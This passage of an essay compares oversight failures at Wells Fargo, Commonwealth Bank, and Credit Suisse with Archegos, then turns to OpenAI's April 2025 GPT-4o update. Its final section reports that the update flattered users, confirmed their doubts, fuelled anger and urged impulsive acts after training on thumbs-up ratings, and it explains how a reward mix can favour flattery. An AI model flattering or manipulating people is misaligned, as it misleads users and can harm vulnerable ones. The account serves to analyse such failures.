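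The facts the directors published support a harsher view. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, though usually deep inside long reports. In May 2015 the Risk Committee asked for the total number of dismissals and got a figure for a single investigation. The directors describe no further request for the total before accurate figures arrived a year later. In February 2016 Hernandez believed that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board, yet the board's pay committee gave in to Stumpf and treated her like the other senior executives. One board committee saw accurate dismissal figures for two of the years in May 2016, although the directors say they learned the scale of the dismissals only from the September 2016 settlements.

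In the board's defence, management gave it a badly misleading number, and Hernandez challenged Tolstedt repeatedly. The inquiry is probably reliable on who told whom what, but less so on how much the directors should have worked out for themselves. The Federal Reserve's 2018 action against the bank also involved replacing three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

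### Penalties and the asset cap

The board withheld or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Stumpf, who resigned in October 2016, lost about $69 million, and Tolstedt lost about $66 million. The board dismissed Russ Anderson in February 2017. The OCC later banned Stumpf from banking and collected $17.5 million from him, and Loughlin paid $1.25 million, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Tolstedt, the only executive to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received probation with home confinement.

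The OCC also brought cases against Russ Anderson and two auditors in 2020. In January 2025 it ordered her to pay $10 million and banned her from the industry, and it ordered the auditors to pay a combined $8.5 million. The auditors settled later that year for $100,000 and $50,000. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), signed in October, dropped the $10 million penalty and the ban against Russ Anderson, who admitted nothing. She must show the order to the head of any bank that wants to employ her. The order states that it is not a judgment on the merits. An OCC spokesperson maintained that the agency's actions were warranted.

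Russ Anderson told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one employee per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, but like Stumpf she counted only the people the bank had caught. Her argument in the OCC proceedings was better. She pointed out that she had no power to lower the sales goals and said that even Tolstedt would have been ignored or replaced for proposing to abolish them. The OCC answered that she had a duty to challenge the goals even if she could not change them. Both points can be true, but a bank that relies on that duty needs someone to keep arguing with the boss who reviews their work.

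The penalty on the bank itself lasted longer. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) describes the cap as unprecedented. The bank could not end it by paying a settlement, and had to submit its improvements to an outside review. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 action on March 5, 2026, after a second outside review and a finding that the new risk controls were effective.

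## Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018: risks that no unit owned

At JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, the businesses had too much control over the people checking them. At Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, business units instead often did not treat operational and legal risks as their own, so risk staff did some of the businesses' work and had less time to check it. For almost three years, nobody at the bank noticed that it was failing to report tens of thousands of large cash deposits to the authorities.

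In August 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, sued the bank over those missing reports. Later that month the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into how the bank was run. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) drew on more than 90 interviews, a staff survey and the bank's internal papers. Laker chaired APRA until 2014, and APRA staff did much of the fieldwork, so the panel was better placed to judge the bank than to judge APRA. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

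### Who did whose job

Commonwealth Bank began work on the three lines model as early as 2010 and was still trying to make it work in 2018. The heads of its five business units had a lot of freedom, and the bank let each unit adapt the model without properly documenting how each version worked.

In December 2015 APRA told the bank to ensure business managers understood they were responsible for operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems. Some senior executives still did not accept this. One told the inquiry that the risk department was accountable for complying with money-laundering law because it ran the compliance project. In August 2016 another objected to penalising people over a damning audit and argued that the only person to hold accountable was a member of the second line. Both views contradict the three lines model, which holds the business accountable.

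Meanwhile, the second line was doing first-line work. In the first half of 2017 the bank found that risk staff in its home loan business were reviewing files, verifying information and making credit decisions. A wider review that finished in early 2018 found risk staff doing the business's work in other units too. Risk staff had also taken the lead on upgrading the systems that tracked the bank's exposure to foreign countries, although they neither owned those systems nor stood to benefit most from them. By late 2017 the risk department had a backlog of 27 unfunded projects, each listed under a second-line executive rather than someone in the business.

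This could happen without anyone intending it. A risk officer who finds that a business has neglected a check can argue about it for months or do the check personally. Doing it personally is quicker but leaves less time to challenge anything else.

Other risks belonged to no unit. In 2006 the bank introduced a system to record the mortgages and other security behind its loans. Eight years later, internal auditors found that the system had never had a business owner. The dispute over who should own it went up to the chief executive, who made two managers joint owners.

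Credit card insurance caused more harm because one unit issued it and another sold it. In April 2015 auditors found that the bank had sold the insurance to about 64,000 people who were unemployed when they applied for a card. These customers could not claim the policy's unemployment benefit unless they first found work. The two units disagreed about what to do, and the executive committee had no mandate to decide for them. The bank did not announce until March 2018 that it would stop selling the product.

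### A second line without much weight

The bank's reporting lines were better than those at Wells Fargo. Each business unit's chief risk officer reported mainly to the bank-wide chief risk officer and had only a secondary line to the head of the business. Laker and colleagues found no case where the secondary line had compromised a risk officer, but they recommended that the bank make sure it didn't. They were more worried that the operational risk and compliance teams lacked people, skills and influence. Many employees saw risk management as low-priority administration.

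Compliance was the weaker of the two functions. The bank had long treated it as a branch of operational risk, and the head of compliance did not report directly to the chief risk officer until December 2016. The bank acknowledged that both functions were understaffed, compliance much more so. The bank also did little to look for wider problems in customer complaints. In 2015 it reported that it had logged 885,849 complaints in twelve months and reviewed 3.4% of them for such problems, finding about 250 potential issues. Two years later, only one full-time employee was doing this work.

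The bank rated its own controls, the steps that prevent or catch a failure. In December 2017 it judged 11.7% of the key controls on its high and very high risks to be marginal or unsatisfactory, above the 10% trigger it had set itself. The figures for security and for keeping systems running both exceeded a limit of 20%.

The rise from 10% to 11.7% is small, but an average like this is a poor guide to danger. A bank could have 95% of its controls working well and still have a serious problem if one of the others was meant to report suspected criminals. The panel therefore wanted more specific measures. One interviewee said people at the bank had assumed the controls were fine because losses had been low.

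### The change that needed no approval

A new product at Commonwealth Bank needed sign-off from the second line. Changes to existing products, processes, systems and suppliers went through a separate process called "Risk in Change", in which the bank assessed how a change would affect its risks. Except for mergers and acquisitions, this process did not require second-line sign-off, even when a change materially altered the bank's risks.

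Risk staff were still supposed to review and challenge these assessments. But in some units they were too busy with the business's work to do this properly, and managers did not consistently consult them. The second line also had to sign off on each unit's regular self-assessment of its risks, which gave it a chance to catch a bad change, perhaps a year after it was made.

The bank had a reasonable excuse, since it made far too many changes for second-line risk staff to approve them all. Laker and colleagues accepted this and recommended that those staff concentrate on the riskiest changes. Someone still has to decide which changes are risky. If the unit making a change decides, the change can escape scrutiny because the unit honestly underestimated its effect.

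AI products have the same problem, because a company can change a system substantially without launching anything new. Suppose it releases a customer service assistant that answers questions, and six months later gives it a new model and the ability to issue refunds. The update creates more risk than the launch did, but Commonwealth Bank's rules would have required the risk department's approval only for the launch. This is a good argument for requiring independent sign-off on major model updates.

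### The cash deposit machines

The deposit machines show how an automated system can go wrong after a successful launch. The best account is a statement of facts that the bank and AUSTRAC agreed on for the court, published with Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

The bank installed its first five machines in May 2012. They counted cash and credited it to an account immediately, and the customer could then send the money abroad. People could deposit cash anonymously and with no daily limit. The bank had to report cash transactions of $10,000 or more to AUSTRAC within ten business days. To do this, it built an automated process that searched for machine deposits carrying either of two transaction codes, and the process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

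In June 2012 someone noticed that the bank's website was showing customers an error message about cash-only deposits. The bank fixed this in November by giving some of those deposits a third code, but nobody added the new code to the search. From November 5, 2012, to September 1, 2015, large deposits with that code generated no reports.

The bank failed to report 53,506 deposits on time, about 50 a day, worth $624.7 million in total. Police were investigating or prosecuting money-laundering syndicates connected to 1,656 of them. The missing reports made up about 95% of those due from the machines but were equivalent to 2.3% of all the cash reports the bank filed in that period. Anyone watching the total number of reports would have seen little wrong, and an engineer checking whether the process still ran would have found that it did. Someone had to compare the large deposits made at the machines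 with the reports filed for them to find the fault.

Several groups were in a position to notice.

| Who | What they could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The retail business, which ran the machines | Whether each large deposit had a matching report | The bank introduced this check in September 2017, two years after the fault came to light. |
| The technology unit behind the reporting systems | Whether the new code affected other systems | After the fault emerged, it set up a way to share information about such changes with the retail business. |
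| Analysts looking for money laundering | Whether large suspicious deposits also had cash reports | They reported suspicious use of the machines from March 2014 but did not spot the gap. |
| Internal auditors | The whole path from deposit to report | They issued severe reports on money-laundering controls in 2013, 2015 and 2016, but AUSTRAC found this fault first. |
| AUSTRAC | Whether the bank's different reports matched | In August 2015 it asked about two deposits that had no cash reports. |

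Once AUSTRAC asked, the bank quickly found the cause, disclosed it on September 8 and filed all the missing reports by September 24. By then the reports had lost much of their value, because investigators need them while they can still trace the money.

Second-line sign-off probably wouldn't have prevented the fault. Replacing a code to remove an error message hardly looks like a material change in risk, so a risk officer might never have seen it. Staff responsible for risk assessments were involved in the launch, but it still went ahead without the required assessment of the machines' money-laundering risk because everyone overlooked it. Regularly comparing deposits with reports would have been more dependable, since it doesn't rely on anyone recognising a dangerous change in advance.

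Another routine change caused a similar failure at about the same time. In October 2012 the bank merged data from two systems and left the account type blank in many records. Its software for detecting suspicious transactions needed that field, so the monitoring did not work as intended on 778,370 accounts. The bank discovered this error itself in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to complete the records.

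### Knowing and not acting

By about July 2015 the bank had evidence that criminal syndicates were laundering several million dollars through the machines. That month it rated the machines' inherent risk as high but added no suitable controls. In July 2016 it reassessed the machines and rated the remaining risk as low, noting that staff were successfully identifying suspicious deposits. Wells Fargo's auditors had made the same mistake when they treated the firing of employees who cheated as proof that the controls worked.

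By May 2017 the number of machines had grown from five to 805, and they were taking about $1.7 billion in cash a month. The obvious remedy was a daily limit on deposits. The bank began introducing one in November 2017, after AUSTRAC had sued, and extended it to most accounts in April 2018. The bank later accepted that earlier limits would have disrupted money laundering by drug syndicates.

In November 2016 the executives who reviewed bonuses considered the missing reports but struggled to work out who was to blame, because they found little documentation and the managers responsible for designing and installing the machines had left the bank. Laker and colleagues thought the executives had focused on finding the individuals who made the error and paid too little attention to the senior leaders accountable for the whole process. The board later cancelled the 2017 short-term bonuses of the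 chief executive and the executives who headed the bank's main units.

In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay a $700 million penalty for the late reports and other breaches, plus $2.5 million in legal costs. AUSTRAC said the penalty would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history if the Federal Court approved it. It was about 7% of the bank's profit for the year to June 2017. Each late report carried a maximum penalty of at least $11 million, so the theoretical total for the late reports alone was close to $600 billion. Commonwealth Bank had argued that the court should treat the late reports as a single course of conduct. Both sides agreed that none of the breaches was deliberate.

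### Repair under supervision

APRA (2018) published the inquiry's report on May 1, 2018, with 35 recommendations. These included making business units the primary owners of their risks, protecting the independence of their risk officers, strengthening second-line oversight of changes and giving the head of compliance direct access to the board. APRA also added $1 billion to the bank's minimum capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must hold to absorb losses. The bank had to meet this extra requirement, which was not a fine, until it satisfied APRA.

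The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, a formal commitment to carry out the repairs. According to Commonwealth Bank (2018), it had to agree a plan within 60 days and make particular executives accountable for each action. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to report on its progress every three months. There was good reason for independent review, because in December 2014 internal auditors had checked five money-laundering problems and found that staff had closed four without fully fixing them.

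As part of the repair, the bank reorganised risk management in its retail unit in February 2018. It moved tasks and staff from the second line (the risk team) to the first (the business itself), which made the risk team much smaller. It also set up a financial crime team inside the retail business. The business was taking back work it should have been doing all along, and the remaining risk staff were supposed to have more time to challenge it. The change therefore did not necessarily weaken the independent check, but it would help only if the risk staff used that time well.

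The reviewer was Promontory, a consulting firm owned by IBM. Its first public report, *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan*, appeared in September 2018, and twelve more followed. APRA halved the extra capital requirement in November 2020 because of the bank's progress (APRA, 2020), although Kavanagh's *APRA cuts CBA's capital add-on* quotes the regulator as saying that a "substantial body of work" remained.

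Promontory's thirteenth and final report found that the bank had completed every milestone by September 30, 2021, and closed all 35 recommendations. According to Commonwealth Bank's summary, Promontory saw considerable improvement in how well business units understood and owned their risks, and thought that meetings now welcomed challenge. APRA kept the remaining $500 million requirement for another year while it checked whether the changes had lasted. APRA (2022) removed the requirement on September 30, 2022, satisfied that the changes were sustainable and well embedded.

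This is fairly good evidence of a real repair, since the regulator went on checking after the bank had finished its list. The cause is harder to identify, because the bank had struggled with the three lines model for eight years and then got a new chief executive, a billion-dollar incentive and an outside reviewer within a few months of each other. APRA's announcement gave no later figure to compare with the 11.7% of weak controls. It covers only the first year after the programme ended, when $500 million of the bank's capital still depended on APRA's verdict.

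## Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2020 to 2021: alarms that the business talked down

In March 2021 Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two largest banks, lost about $5.5 billion because one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay. Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. Unlike at JPMorgan, where a new risk model had made a limit breach disappear, the breaches at Credit Suisse stayed visible for most of a year, while the staff who monitored them discussed what to do and the bank kept trading.

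Four directors from the boards of the bank and its subsidiaries investigated with the law firm Paul, Weiss. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and describes no fraud by the bank's staff. The directors concluded that the bank's risk systems worked well enough, because the dangers "were identified and were conspicuous".

A bank's directors have reasons to go easy on its boards. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in Risk.net, criticises the bank's directors for not mentioning US rules that required a board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports from the units holding these trades. But Britain's banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined two of the bank's subsidiaries £87 million, and its *Final Notice* (2023) reaches conclusions about the risk staff similar to those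 of the directors' investigation. The notice takes some of its facts from that investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### How margin protects a bank

Archegos made most of its bets through swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gain on a company's shares, and the client pays the bank interest plus any loss. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains and losses cancel out as long as the client keeps paying. If the client stops, the bank is left holding shares that are probably falling.

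Initial margin is the deposit that covers this danger. Suppose a client wants a swap on $100 million of shares. With a 20% margin, the client deposits $20 million, and the bank can sell the shares for up to 20% less than their value at the last payment without losing money. With a 7.5% margin, the deposit covers a fall of only 7.5%.

Archegos's swaps had static margin: the bank fixed the deposit in dollars at the start, typically for two years. As the shares rose, the deposit therefore covered a smaller part of the position. If the shares in the example doubled to $200 million, the bank would owe the client the $100 million gain and still hold a deposit of only $7.5 million, less than 4% of the position. With dynamic margin, the bank avoids this by regularly recalculating the deposit, and it can require a larger one for positions that would be hard to sell. Credit Suisse used dynamic margin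 when it lent Archegos money to buy shares, but not for the swaps.

### Two teams watching one client

Archegos was a client of Prime Services, the Credit Suisse business that served hedge funds. Prime Services had its own risk unit, Prime Services Risk (PSR), whose head reported to the heads of the business. PSR approved margin rates, asked clients for more margin and checked that they stayed within their limits.

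Credit Risk Management (CRM), part of the second line, rated each client's credit and set the limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, CRM could also veto any credit risk it considered unacceptable. On paper, this gave it more power to stop the business than Wells Fargo's chief risk officer had over the branch network.

But CRM depended on PSR for much of its information. Its own system showed Archegos's total holdings but not the individual positions, and it had to ask PSR to run any stress test designed for a particular client. An AI safety team that needs the product team to run its evaluations would have the same problem.

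Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees that were supposed to watch for this kind of risk, though some were part of others. One was a group of specialists in this problem, but neither Prime Services nor the oversight committee asked them for a full assessment.

PSR's American team had also lost much of its experience. It shrank only from nine people in January 2017 to eight in January 2021, but it went from two managing directors to one and from three vice presidents to one, and gained two junior associates. Several people with senior titles had less risk experience than their predecessors. The analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients. CRM was stretched too. Of the 94 managing directors in the bank's wider risk department in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021.

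In February 2020 the head of PSR died in an accident. The heads of the business replaced him with a manager who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing for the desk that traded these swaps. He had never held a risk job, and Archegos had been one of his clients. He remained its main contact at the bank, so he had to ask for more money from a client he had spent years keeping happy. Credit Suisse's special committee accepted that business managers can become good risk managers, but this one had to learn the work mainly from people junior to him.

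It was also unclear whom he answered to. Prime Services had two heads, one in New York and one in London, and neither thought he was responsible for swaps with American clients. Both received a weekly report on a few clients that needed attention, and Archegos was in it from November 2019. The bank therefore had a risk unit close to the client but no one clearly responsible above it, a gap like those at Commonwealth Bank.

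### Cheaper margin and a milder test

In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins on its swaps, pointing out that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut them from an average of about 20% to a standard rate of 7.5%. The cut was defensible at the time. Archegos's swaps were mostly bets that shares would fall, and they partly offset the shares it had bought with the bank's loans. PSR and CRM approved the cut after calculating that Archegos's total margin would be almost three times the bank's exposure in a severe crash. Archegos also agreed to post extra margin on any position that was large compared with daily trading in that share. Credit Suisse never charged the extra margin, although many positions later qualified.

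Early in 2020 Archegos began using swaps to bet on rising prices too. By September it had about $7.2 billion in bets on rising prices and $2.3 billion in bets on falling ones, and the average margin on its swaps was 5.9%. The bank kept giving Archegos the discount even though the reason for it no longer applied.

CRM had set two main limits. One was a $20 million cap on "potential exposure", an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. Like value at risk, the estimate excluded the worst 5% of outcomes. It passed $200 million in April 2020 and reached about $530 million in August.

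Staff in both teams discounted these figures because the bank had changed the calculation in January and data errors had inflated some results. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers the distrust unwarranted, since the bank confirmed in February 2021 that the model was working properly. That judgment seems too favorable to the model, which put the potential exposure at about $220,000 on March 5, three weeks before the default. Staff had good reason to doubt the model, but they seem to have done so mainly when its figures were high.

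The other limit applied to a stress test, which most of the staff trusted more. The test estimated the bank's exposure if shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in Japan and emerging markets. On July 22, 2020, the result was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. In late August the new head of PSR proposed a milder test, with falls of 20% and 30%. He argued that Archegos mostly held large-company shares that the bank could sell quickly, and CRM agreed.

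Archegos also failed the milder test, with a result on September 1 that was nearly twice the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority dates the switch to October and notes that CRM kept running the severe test alongside the milder one. It also found that the bank normally used the milder test for clients whose trades, unlike Archegos's swaps, were easy to exit and often had dynamic margin.

Breaches of credit limits were too common at Credit Suisse to cause much alarm. In October 2020 internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches in the investment bank's trading business. Breaches caused by clients' trading had been open for 47 days on average, and those caused by market movements for 100 days. Very few can have led to a loss like the one from Archegos, which is a reason for caution about drawing lessons from failures alone.

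### An analyst's warning and a new committee

On September 1, 2020, the Credit Risk Management (CRM) analyst who covered Archegos told Prime Services Risk (PSR) that CRM was "beyond full" at the existing margins and that any new bets on rising prices would need higher margins. Two days later he wrote to his supervisor that everyone in PSR he trusted to "have a backbone" had left and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the team. He no longer considered PSR a reliable first line of defense. His supervisor agreed that PSR was doing too little.

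They asked PSR again what had changed, and PSR answered that it was making progress, which was partly true. Archegos moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares away from the bank, and the trading desk turned down some new trades. But on September 9 the bank renewed six swaps worth $78 million at the old rate of 7.5%.

Archegos also added bets against the market as a whole, as PSR had asked. These improved its stress test results more than they reduced the danger, because the test assumed that all shares in a region fell together, in which case a bet against the market pays off. The main danger was Archegos's heavy bets on a handful of companies, whose shares could fall while the market stayed up.

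CRM then took Archegos to a new oversight committee. The bank had created the committee after another hedge fund, Malachite, collapsed in March 2020. The collapse cost the bank $214 million, and Malachite had earned it less than $7 million in six years. Internal auditors blamed the loss partly on static margin and on limit breaches that had been ignored. The committee was supposed to compare what risky clients earned for the bank with what they could cost it. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer led the committee, and the head of the whole share-trading business was a member.

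At the first meeting, on September 29, the papers showed that Archegos had brought in $9.7 million so far that year and had a stress exposure of $921 million. The head of PSR explained that his team and CRM had already agreed what to do. The committee told CRM to report any changes and decided to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting". It set no date for that meeting or for ending the breaches, and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

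Its one useful request was for a comparison of Archegos's actual margin with what the bank's standard rules would require. Nobody produced the comparison, and none of the CRM and PSR staff involved remembered the request. CRM had asked PSR for the same figure several times and could not recall getting an answer.

Committee members later described the discussions as "collegial", and one said the committee had no "teeth". They mostly kept quiet about clients outside their own business. The committee could refer a case to the chief executive of the investment bank only if its members disagreed, so a polite consensus was enough to keep a problem from going any higher. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors found in November 2021 that the bank had marked some of the repairs it promised after Malachite as finished before fixing the underlying problems. Deadlines with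 automatic consequences would at least have forced someone to ask for more time.

### CRM makes the business's case

Three days after the meeting, CRM asked the bank's British risk officers to raise Archegos's stress-test limit from $400 million to $900 million for several weeks. The British subsidiary that held Archegos's swaps applied its own stress test, and Archegos was at $799 million. The analyst who had complained about PSR a month earlier sent the request on his team's behalf.

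It read much like something the business might have written. Archegos always paid on time and had been willing to reduce its exposure, and it was a "significant relationship for Prime Services". A sudden increase in margin might do "irreversible damage" to that relationship, since Archegos had several other banks to choose from. CRM also took comfort from the bank's contractual right to demand more margin or end the swaps. But the business saw demanding more margin without the client's agreement as a "nuclear" option and never seriously considered it.

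British credit staff had noted that the bank would need several days to sell Archegos's positions. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that this information reached the person who approved the request that evening. It also pointed out that the new limit was only $100 million below the limit for the governments and clearing houses the subsidiary considered safest. No client with a lower credit rating than Archegos received a special limit from either British subsidiary during the 15 months the regulator examined.

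CRM's staff still considered Archegos dangerous, but they had gone along with PSR's plan to reduce the risk gradually, which would leave Archegos over its limits in the meantime. To avoid reporting a breach they needed a higher limit, and to get one they had to argue that Archegos was safe. Once the second line has accepted the business's plan, it also has to defend its decision to accept it.

In December the bank moved the swaps to another British subsidiary with a limit of $800 million, and Archegos immediately exceeded that limit. PSR gave up several contract terms to finish the move before the end of the year. The bank could no longer demand more margin on the same day and had to give three days' notice.

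In January 2021 CRM lowered Archegos's credit rating because of its borrowing, volatile results and concentrated bets. In the same review it recommended raising the limit on potential exposure from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guideline for the new rating was $10 million. It also doubled the main stress limit to $500 million without giving a separate reason. Potential exposure was then about $46 million, which was over the old limit but under the proposed one. By the time the investment bank's chief risk officer approved the new limit on February 9, potential exposure had risen about tenfold.

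### Three billion, one billion, 250 million

CRM pushed harder in February. On the day of that approval, CRM's head of hedge fund credit told PSR that Archegos needed to deposit about $1 billion more. He also asked why the bank had contractual rights if it could use them only when the client didn't mind. The head of PSR replied that asking for $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". PSR asked for $750 million and got $500 million, nearly all of which Archegos already had at the bank.

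The head of PSR also asked a software team how dynamic margin would affect Archegos. The team applied the rules that already governed Archegos's loans and calculated that Archegos would have to add about $3 billion to the $1 billion the bank then held against the swaps. Even these rules were lenient, because in 2017 the bank had dropped a charge for betting too heavily in one direction. The head of PSR told his analyst to write more lenient rules, which required about $1.3 billion. He later said he had wanted to match other banks, which charged Archegos between 15% and 20%.

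| Extra margin | Where the figure came from | Who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 billion | CRM's estimate of what would bring Archegos within its new stress limit | CRM told PSR on February 9. |
| About $3 billion | The rules for Archegos's loans, applied to its swaps | The software team told the head of PSR on February 10. Investigators found no evidence that he told CRM. |
| About $1.3 billion | PSR's gentler rules | The head of PSR and his analyst. PSR sent Archegos the rules on February 24 and an updated figure on March 17. |
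| $250 million | The oversight committee's fallback | Everyone at the meeting on March 8, though none of them could later say how they had arrived at it. |

The $1.3 billion looks strict compared with CRM's estimate. Only someone who knew about the $3 billion would think it lenient, and PSR was apparently the only risk team that knew.

The oversight committee discussed Archegos for the second time on March 8. Its members learned that Archegos's swaps had grown to $20 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next largest client. They wanted Archegos on dynamic margin within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank was to ask for $250 million instead. Some participants thought the head of the share-trading business had suggested that amount. Committee members knew that PSR had sent Archegos a proposal, but it is unclear whether anyone told them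 what it would cost, and they do not seem to have asked.

The committee also did not hear at the meeting that Archegos had indicated to CRM that it held much the same positions at its other banks. This was the most worrying piece of information, and the reason CRM wanted Archegos back on the committee's agenda. In February the PSR analyst warned his boss that if something went wrong, all the banks would try to sell at once. His boss replied without addressing the warning, and later said he had probably read only the end of the message. The day after the PSR analyst's warning, the CRM analyst sent a similar one to his own superiors.

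Archegos kept putting off the dynamic margin proposal and withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains from the bank between March 11 and 19. PSR and CRM approved every payment. The contract required them to, but the bank could have demanded more initial margin at the same time, on three days' notice. The bank also never collected the $250 million.

### Sixteen million dollars a year

Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, began to fall sharply on March 22. Two days later Archegos told the bank that it could not meet the next margin call, of about $2.7 billion. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos that evening. Its name had appeared once in material sent to the board, on page 47 of an appendix. According to Fortune (2021), Thomas Gottstein, the bank's chief executive, said that staff had discussed Archegos but not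 escalated it, and that nobody had acted on the limit breaches.

The business had been protecting revenue from Archegos of about $16 million in 2020, which it expected to rise to $40 million in 2021. At $40 million a year, it would have taken more than 137 years to earn what the bank lost.

Other banks misjudged Archegos too. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion, and Credit Suisse's special committee thought Archegos had likely deceived the bank about the extent of its positions. But Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported no significant losses. In October 2020, Archegos had also told CRM that Credit Suisse was its only bank still using static margin on the swaps alone.

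The special committee declined to estimate how much earlier action would have saved. An extra $3 billion would have covered a little over half the loss. Archegos said in February that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. If that was true, it could have paid. If it had taken its business elsewhere instead, as PSR feared, Credit Suisse would have been better off.

Moving clients to dynamic margin was not very difficult. The bank moved four in the six months before the default and 195 in about 90 days afterwards. PSR had also known since September 2020 of a software change that would have stopped the margin on swaps from shrinking as prices rose, if the client agreed. The change would have cost about $150,000, but the business never funded it.

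## OpenAI and Google, 2025 to 2026: who judges a live model and where safety teams report

Credit Suisse left Archegos on the same cheap margin terms for months after the first limit breaches. OpenAI acted faster in April 2025, when it withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within about five days. But some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release, and the company went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. A year later, OpenAI and Google changed whom many of their safety staff report to.

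OpenAI wrote both detailed accounts of the update, and most of what the public knows about the reorganisations comes from leaked memos and anonymous employees.

### An update trained to please

The update changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems or those becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

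The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. In one stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several "reward signals" score them. One signal might measure correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.2. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

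Several changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI staff tested them separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI put the update through its usual review before releasing it.

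| Check | What it showed | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Favoured release |
| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI overrode these doubts |
| Safety tests | These mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide | Could block a release, but did not track sycophancy |
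| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the update | Tipped the decision towards release |

OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial relied on such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A good result was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, and much weaker evidence that the answers were good for the people who received them. This limits the trial's value, even though it looks like the strongest evidence in the table because real people used the actual product. JPMorgan's traders had a similar advantage when they helped design the model that measured their risk, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have been trying to suppress a warning.

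The testers' warning was vague. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the testers explicitly flagged it in this update, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Other staff were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process, and OpenAI had not assigned anyone who understood these risks to check for them before a release.

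The company then had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease. "In the end, we decided to launch the model," OpenAI wrote, without saying who "we" were. Who made the decision is the most important fact missing from the case. If the head of the product overruled a safety team, the decision resembles those at the banks, but if the safety staff looked at the same data and agreed, it was an honest mistake by people who lacked the right test.

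The decision was also more defensible at the time than it looks now. A company that held back every update that felt slightly wrong to somebody would release very few. The disagreement is about who has to prove their case when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI put that burden on the doubters, who had only impressions to set against measurements.

In April 2025 Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked OpenAI who led its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had led it for two months and decided which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised." The Financial Times had reported the previous week that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. None of these reports shows that the group reviewed the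 GPT-4o update, and it might well have considered flattery outside its remit because it dealt with severe risks.

OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to a later Financial Times article based on accounts from ten current and former employees (summarised in TechBriefly, 2026). Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, had left for Anthropic, a rival. Her expertise was close to what the April review had lacked. But people change jobs for many reasons, and her departure doesn't show that product managers had ignored her.

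### How OpenAI withdrew it

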